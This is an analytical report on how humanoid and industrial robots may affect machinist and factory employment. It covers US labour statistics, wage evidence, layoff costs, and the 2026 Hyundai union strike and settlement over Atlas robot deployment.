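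### Jobs now and the outlook to 2035

American manufacturing employment rose only slightly, from 12.62 million in August 2025 to nearly 12.64 million in August 2026, when 3.3 percent of manufacturing workers were unemployed, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). The previous year was weaker, with factories losing jobs for five months in a row up to September 2025, according to the Manufacturing Institute's *Manufacturing Job Losses Mount Despite Stronger September Nonfarm Gains*.

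The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts a 0.4 percent fall in production jobs over the next decade as factories install more automated machinery. The outlook is slightly better for machinists and much worse for toolmakers. The total in the table includes the self-employed.

| Occupation (United States) | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
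| Machinists | 288,300 | 291,200 | +1% |
| Tool and die makers | 56,700 | 51,500 | −9% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

The agency expects these changes to come from familiar machines, and names computer-controlled machine tools, automatic loaders and high-speed machining as reasons each machinist will get more done. It also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. The projections are therefore based on the assumption that general-purpose robots will have little effect, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

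Projections for these trades have been badly wrong before. In 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 469,500 machinists and toolmakers and expected 5,400 more by 2028. By 2025 there were 344,900, 27 percent fewer than in 2018. General-purpose robots can't be the reason, because hardly any were in use in those years. Older kinds of automation, the pandemic and changes in how the agency makes its estimates may all have contributed.

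### How large an effect would show?

Occupational counts come from surveys, so they move a little from year to year by chance. Suppose a survey estimates that an occupation has N workers, with a standard error of e as a share of N. Two independent surveys have about an 80 percent chance of revealing a real change, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, if the change is at least

4 × e × N

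The standard errors in the table are illustrative.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Standard error | Smallest change likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 288,300 | 1.5% | 17,300 jobs (6%) |
| Welders | 416,200 | 1.5% | 25,000 jobs (6%) |
| Aircraft assemblers | 34,000 | 5% | 6,800 jobs (20%) |

If each robot replaced one machinist, a visible fall in machinist employment would take 17,300 robots. That is more than twice the generous estimate of 8,000 humanoids in all the world's factories. The American survey also pools about three years of responses, so a sudden change would appear late and look smaller than it was.

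The effect of humanoid robots is no easier to detect in pay. If all 8,000 humanoids were in the United States and each lowered national wages as much as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an industrial robot did, the median American hourly wage of $24.51 would be about half a cent lower.

The first convincing evidence of how robots affect jobs will more likely come from the payrolls of particular plants than from national surveys. If Hyundai puts thousands of robots into factories that employ tens of thousands of people, an effect could appear in its staffing records years before it appears in the surveys.

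### Tariffs, defence orders and retirements

Even a large fall in employment could have other causes. Each tends to leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Jobs | Pay compared with other trades | Labour per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| More defence or airliner orders | Up | Up | Little change |
| Tariffs that hurt a plant's sales | Down | Flat or down | Little change |
| Retirements that outpace recruitment | Down | Up | Little change |
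| Robots that replace workers | Down, unless sales grow enough | Flat or down | Down |

Labour per unit is the most useful column, but a fall in it doesn't prove that robots were the cause. Aircraft makers need fewer hours per aircraft as they gain experience with a model, whether or not they buy robots, and better machine tools also reduce the hours needed. To isolate the effect of robots, a researcher would have to compare plants that adopted them with similar plants that didn't.

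Tariffs and robots can also reduce employment at the same time. Hyundai's operating profit fell 30.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 after the United States imposed tariffs, although its sales rose, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). Tariffs could lead such a carmaker both to hire fewer people and to buy robots, and observers would then attribute all the missing jobs to the robots.

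In aerospace, by contrast, employment figures probably understate how much work automation is displacing. Airbus is trying to raise its monthly output and American arms makers are expanding, so a plant could automate a good deal of drilling and still need every mechanic it has. Displacement would become visible only when orders slowed, and people would probably attribute it to the slowdown.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) tracks employment and wages in American occupations from 2019 to 2024, grouping the occupations by Frey and Osborne's 2017 automation-risk scores. Employment was weaker in the high- and moderate-risk groups than in the low-risk group, while wages rose in all three. This pattern is consistent with automation slowly reducing demand for some kinds of work. But the period includes the pandemic, and the scores estimate what machines might be able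 to do, not what employers installed.

### Is there a shortage of skilled workers?

Manufacturers often argue that robots will fill jobs nobody wants. *CNC Machining Career Opportunities* (2026), a guide for students, repeats a popular forecast that American manufacturers will have 2.1 million unfilled jobs by 2030. That would be about one for every six jobs in the industry now.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 30,400 openings a year for machinists and toolmakers, but this figure does not show that there is a shortage of workers. All of the openings are to replace people who retire, leave the labour force or change occupation, and the occupation is expected to shrink despite them. The projections are not evidence against a shortage either, because the agency's method assumes that the supply of workers will match demand.

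Pay is a better test, as it was for the shortage that employers reported in the 1970s.

| United States | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists and toolmakers, jobs | 469,500 | 344,900 | −27% |
| Machinists and toolmakers, median pay | $44,950 | $59,620 | +33% |
| All occupations, median pay | $38,640 | $50,980 | +32% |

Consumer prices rose by about 28 percent over the same period, so the real pay of machinists and toolmakers rose by roughly 4 percent in seven years. They earned 16 percent more than the median American worker in 2018 and 17 percent more in 2025. If the number of people willing to work as machinists had fallen much faster than demand, that gap should have widened. It hardly did, so demand seems to have fallen about as fast as supply.

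The labor market for machinists looks slightly tighter in the latest year. Their median pay rose 4.6 percent, from $56,150 in May 2024 to $58,750 in May 2025, compared with about 3 percent for all occupations. Pay for the less skilled workers who run metal and plastic machines rose only about 2 percent from the 2024 figure of $46,800 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Metal and Plastic Machine Workers*. Employers may be competing harder for people who can set up a machine than for people who tend one. But the agency's pooled survey is poorly suited to comparing single years, so a difference this small is weak evidence.

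Some shortages can exist without raising the national median wage, but they don't add up to a general shortage that would protect skilled workers from automation. A small shop with a fixed-price contract may be unable to raise wages, so it turns work away. Other shortages are too local or specialised to show up in the median, such as a shortage of toolmakers near one aircraft plant.

### What a lost job costs

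Workers who lose a long-held factory job usually lose much more than the pay they miss while looking for another. In a 1993 paper, the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied Pennsylvania workers who had left struggling firms after at least six years there. Years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. At the median machinist's pay, that would be a loss of about $14,700 a year.

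Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that laid-off workers lose much more in earnings when unemployment is high. American men who lost a job in a mass layoff after several years in it lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in September 2025, so the loss for a machinist laid off then would have been closer to 1.4 years of earnings, which is more than $80,000.

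Neither study is about robots, and the second covers all kinds of work. Losing a job to robots could be worse than the average layoff, because other employers may be buying the same robots and need the same skill less. It could also be milder if the change comes slowly. The German machine operators who were most exposed to industrial robots lost far less than the workers in these studies, largely because most of them never had to leave their plants.

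### Apprentices and new hires

Employers who reduce staff slowly usually start by not replacing people who leave. Suppose robots removed the need for 5,000 machinists and toolmakers a year. Total employment in the two trades would fall by 1.4 percent, which a survey could easily miss. But if employers made the whole cut by hiring less, with no layoffs, yearly openings would fall from 30,400 to 25,400, or by 16 percent.

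Apprentices and trainees are therefore the most useful group to track, as the German evidence on young entrants also suggests. The best measure would compare the number of new apprentices in each trade at plants that have bought general-purpose robots with the number at plants that haven't. A fall in the national total would be weaker evidence of the robots' effect, because employers sometimes train fewer people even when they say they need more, as they did in the 1970s.

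A fall in training could also create the shortage that employers fear. Today's beginners would be setting up machines in ten years. If robots take over loading and deburring, a shop loses the simple work that beginners learn on. It may later be unable to replace its experienced machinists at any wage, which would make more automation look unavoidable.

### What unions can bargain over

Collective bargaining can affect when robots arrive, which tasks they take and who receives the savings. The size of those savings depends on how good the robots are. The half-speed robot in the machine-shop example saved its owner $7,000 a year by doing most of one machinist's work. A machinist who lost her job and then earned 25 percent less would be $14,700 a year worse off, so even all the savings wouldn't fully compensate her. If the robot cost $14 per human-equivalent hour instead of $36, it would save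 about $47,000 a year, and the shop could compensate her fully and keep most of the money.

This suggests that unions will find it easiest to delay robots now, but will gain the most by sharing in the profits from them later. An employer loses little by waiting two years for a robot that barely pays for itself. Once robots save a lot of money, the employer has more reason to resist a delay and more money to buy the union's agreement.

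A union's strength also depends on whether the factory can run without its members. Partial automation may not weaken a strike much, because a car line stops when any station on it stops. Robots that fetched every part would be of little use to a carmaker whose welders and fitters had walked out. The threat to the union's bargaining power would come when robots could staff nearly the whole line.

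### The dispute at Hyundai

The first large test took place in South Korea in 2026. In January, Hyundai Motor Group showed the production version of its Atlas humanoid, and its plan to use the robots from 2028 helped push its shares to record highs. In an internal letter quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), the union warned that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement. Hyundai replied that the robots would mostly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

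The union, a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union with almost 40,000 members, then raised the matter in its annual pay talks, which opened on 6 May. It asked for AI-related guarantees of employment and working conditions. It also made more familiar demands for 149,600 won (about $110) more in monthly base pay, a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, and a later retirement age. At the eighth round of talks, the union insisted that Hyundai must not use AI to replace workers. Hyundai answered that existing laws gave enough protection and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment, according to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*.

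On 24 June the members voted to authorise a strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, puts support at 92 percent, while Lee puts it at just over 86 percent of the membership. The figures are consistent if 92 percent is the share of those who voted and about 6 percent of members didn't vote. The vote covered all the demands together, so we can't tell from it how many members would have gone on strike over robots alone.

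One proposal, a fixed monthly salary, dealt with robots indirectly. Hyundai's workers are paid by the hour and depend on overtime and night-shift allowances, so a robot could cut a worker's income even if she kept her job. On 8 July the two sides agreed to study a fixed salary, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). The study has no deadline. If robots halved the overtime of a worker who earns 3 million won in basic pay and 1 million in overtime, she would lose an eighth of her income under the present system and nothing under a fixed salary. A fixed salary would also give Hyundai less reason to buy robots that shorten hours without removing jobs, because the company would still owe the same pay.

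Partial strikes at Hyundai Motor began on 13 July. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal, which described them as the car industry's first stoppage over humanoids. 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, reports that by 21 August the union had struck 15 times for a total of 60 hours, ending with its first full-day strike since 2016. Because the plants work two shifts, production stopped for about 120 hours. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives industry estimates of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, reports a lower figure of more than 1 trillion won.

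### Was Atlas the issue?

Hyundai said that the union's demands were mainly about pay, bonuses and retirement, and that robots in Korean factories were "not part of the current labor-management discussions". Ars Technica published the company's statement on 22 July in *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026).

The statement is narrow because there was no Korean deployment to discuss. Hyundai had decided to use Atlas only at its plant in Georgia, in the United States, and had made no decision about Korea. The union still put job guarantees related to AI on the agenda, and Hyundai argued against them in the talks. Lee names physical AI and robotics as one of the key issues that held up the deal. 최 lists the main points of conflict as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and doesn't mention robots. From these accounts, I think robots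 gave the members a new reason to want job security, but most of the hard bargaining was about money.

The settlement supports that view. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August.

| Subject | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more (about $72) |
| Bonus | 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
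| Retirement age | 65 | 65, if the law changes |
| AI and robots | Guaranteed jobs and working conditions; no robots without agreement | Information about new technology and a joint response to it |
| Hiring | – | 500 production workers by the end of 2028 |

The company had offered 80,000 won more base pay, and the union won less than a third of the difference between that offer and its demand. The union estimated the whole package at 40.84 million won (about $30,000) per worker, according to *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), a left-wing account that is hostile to the deal and doubts the union's arithmetic.

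Hyundai's union won the right to be told about robots but not to refuse them. Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* suggests that the promise of openness eased some of the workers' fears. It may have, but a worker who learns a year in advance that a robot will do her job still has to find another one. The information is most useful if the union can use it to strike before the robots arrive.

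Hyundai has promised to hire 200 people in 2027 and 300 in 2028, together about 1.3 percent of the union's membership. The company has shed nearly 10,000 jobs in the past decade, according to the World Socialist Web Site. If more than 500 workers retire over those two years, the workforce will shrink despite the hiring.

Hyundai Motor union members approved the tentative wage agreement on 31 August with 61.55 percent of the votes cast (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). More than a fifth of members didn't vote, so only 48.4 percent of all members voted in favor.

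### Trading new methods for jobs

Hyundai and its union have made this kind of deal before. Before the pandemic, outside experts told a joint committee that changes in car technology would cut the company's manufacturing workforce by about 20 percent by 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* reports that the two sides partly agreed to make the reduction through retirements. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement* reports that in 2023 the union accepted hypercasting in a deal that included 800 new production workers. Hypercasting forms a car's body in one piece instead of welding it from many.

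These agreements let current members keep their jobs and the company introduce new methods, but much of the loss falls on people who might have been hired later. Raising the retirement age to 65 could add to that loss, because fewer posts would fall vacant and Hyundai would have to hire fewer young people or introduce its robots more slowly. The company already rehires some retired workers on temporary contracts, and critics told Herald Business that expanding the scheme could leave fewer openings for new permanent staff.

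The union can stop a line in Ulsan, but it doesn't represent the workers in Georgia, where Atlas will start. If the robots do well there, Hyundai could threaten to build more of its cars in America, and a veto on robots in Korea wouldn't protect the union's members from losing that work.

A South Korean labour law that took effect in 2026 allows collective bargaining over business decisions that substantially change working conditions, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*. Kwon (2026) reports in *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns* that the union at General Motors' Korean operations asked in June for a joint say over the use of AI and a committee to oversee automation at suppliers.

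### Aerospace contracts

American aircraft workers have recently been in a strong bargaining position because their employers have more orders than they can fill. About 33,000 machinists at Boeing went on strike for more than seven weeks in 2024 and won pay rises of 38 percent over four years. Aircraft assemblers' pay is a poor indicator of a labour shortage, because union contracts like this one partly reflect what a strike could cost the company.

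The best-known terms of the Boeing contract cover pay, retirement savings and a promise to build the company's next airliner in the Seattle area. Boeing could keep that promise with a heavily automated factory, so it protects where the work is done but not the tasks themselves. None of these terms deals with new technology, but the contract may still have a clause that does, because a renewed contract can carry older clauses forward without anyone announcing them.

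Lockheed Martin's machinists in Fort Worth, Texas, ratified a five-year contract in July 2026, while a military build-up was raising production (Garcia, 2026, *Lockheed Martin settles on terms with union workers*). The ratification doesn't show whether the contract restricts automation, so neither agreement is good evidence that aerospace unions have, or lack, a say over robots. The Lockheed contract runs until 2031. If it doesn't restrict automation, robots that are too slow and expensive for aircraft work today could become cost-competitive before the machinists' next regular chance to negotiate restrictions.
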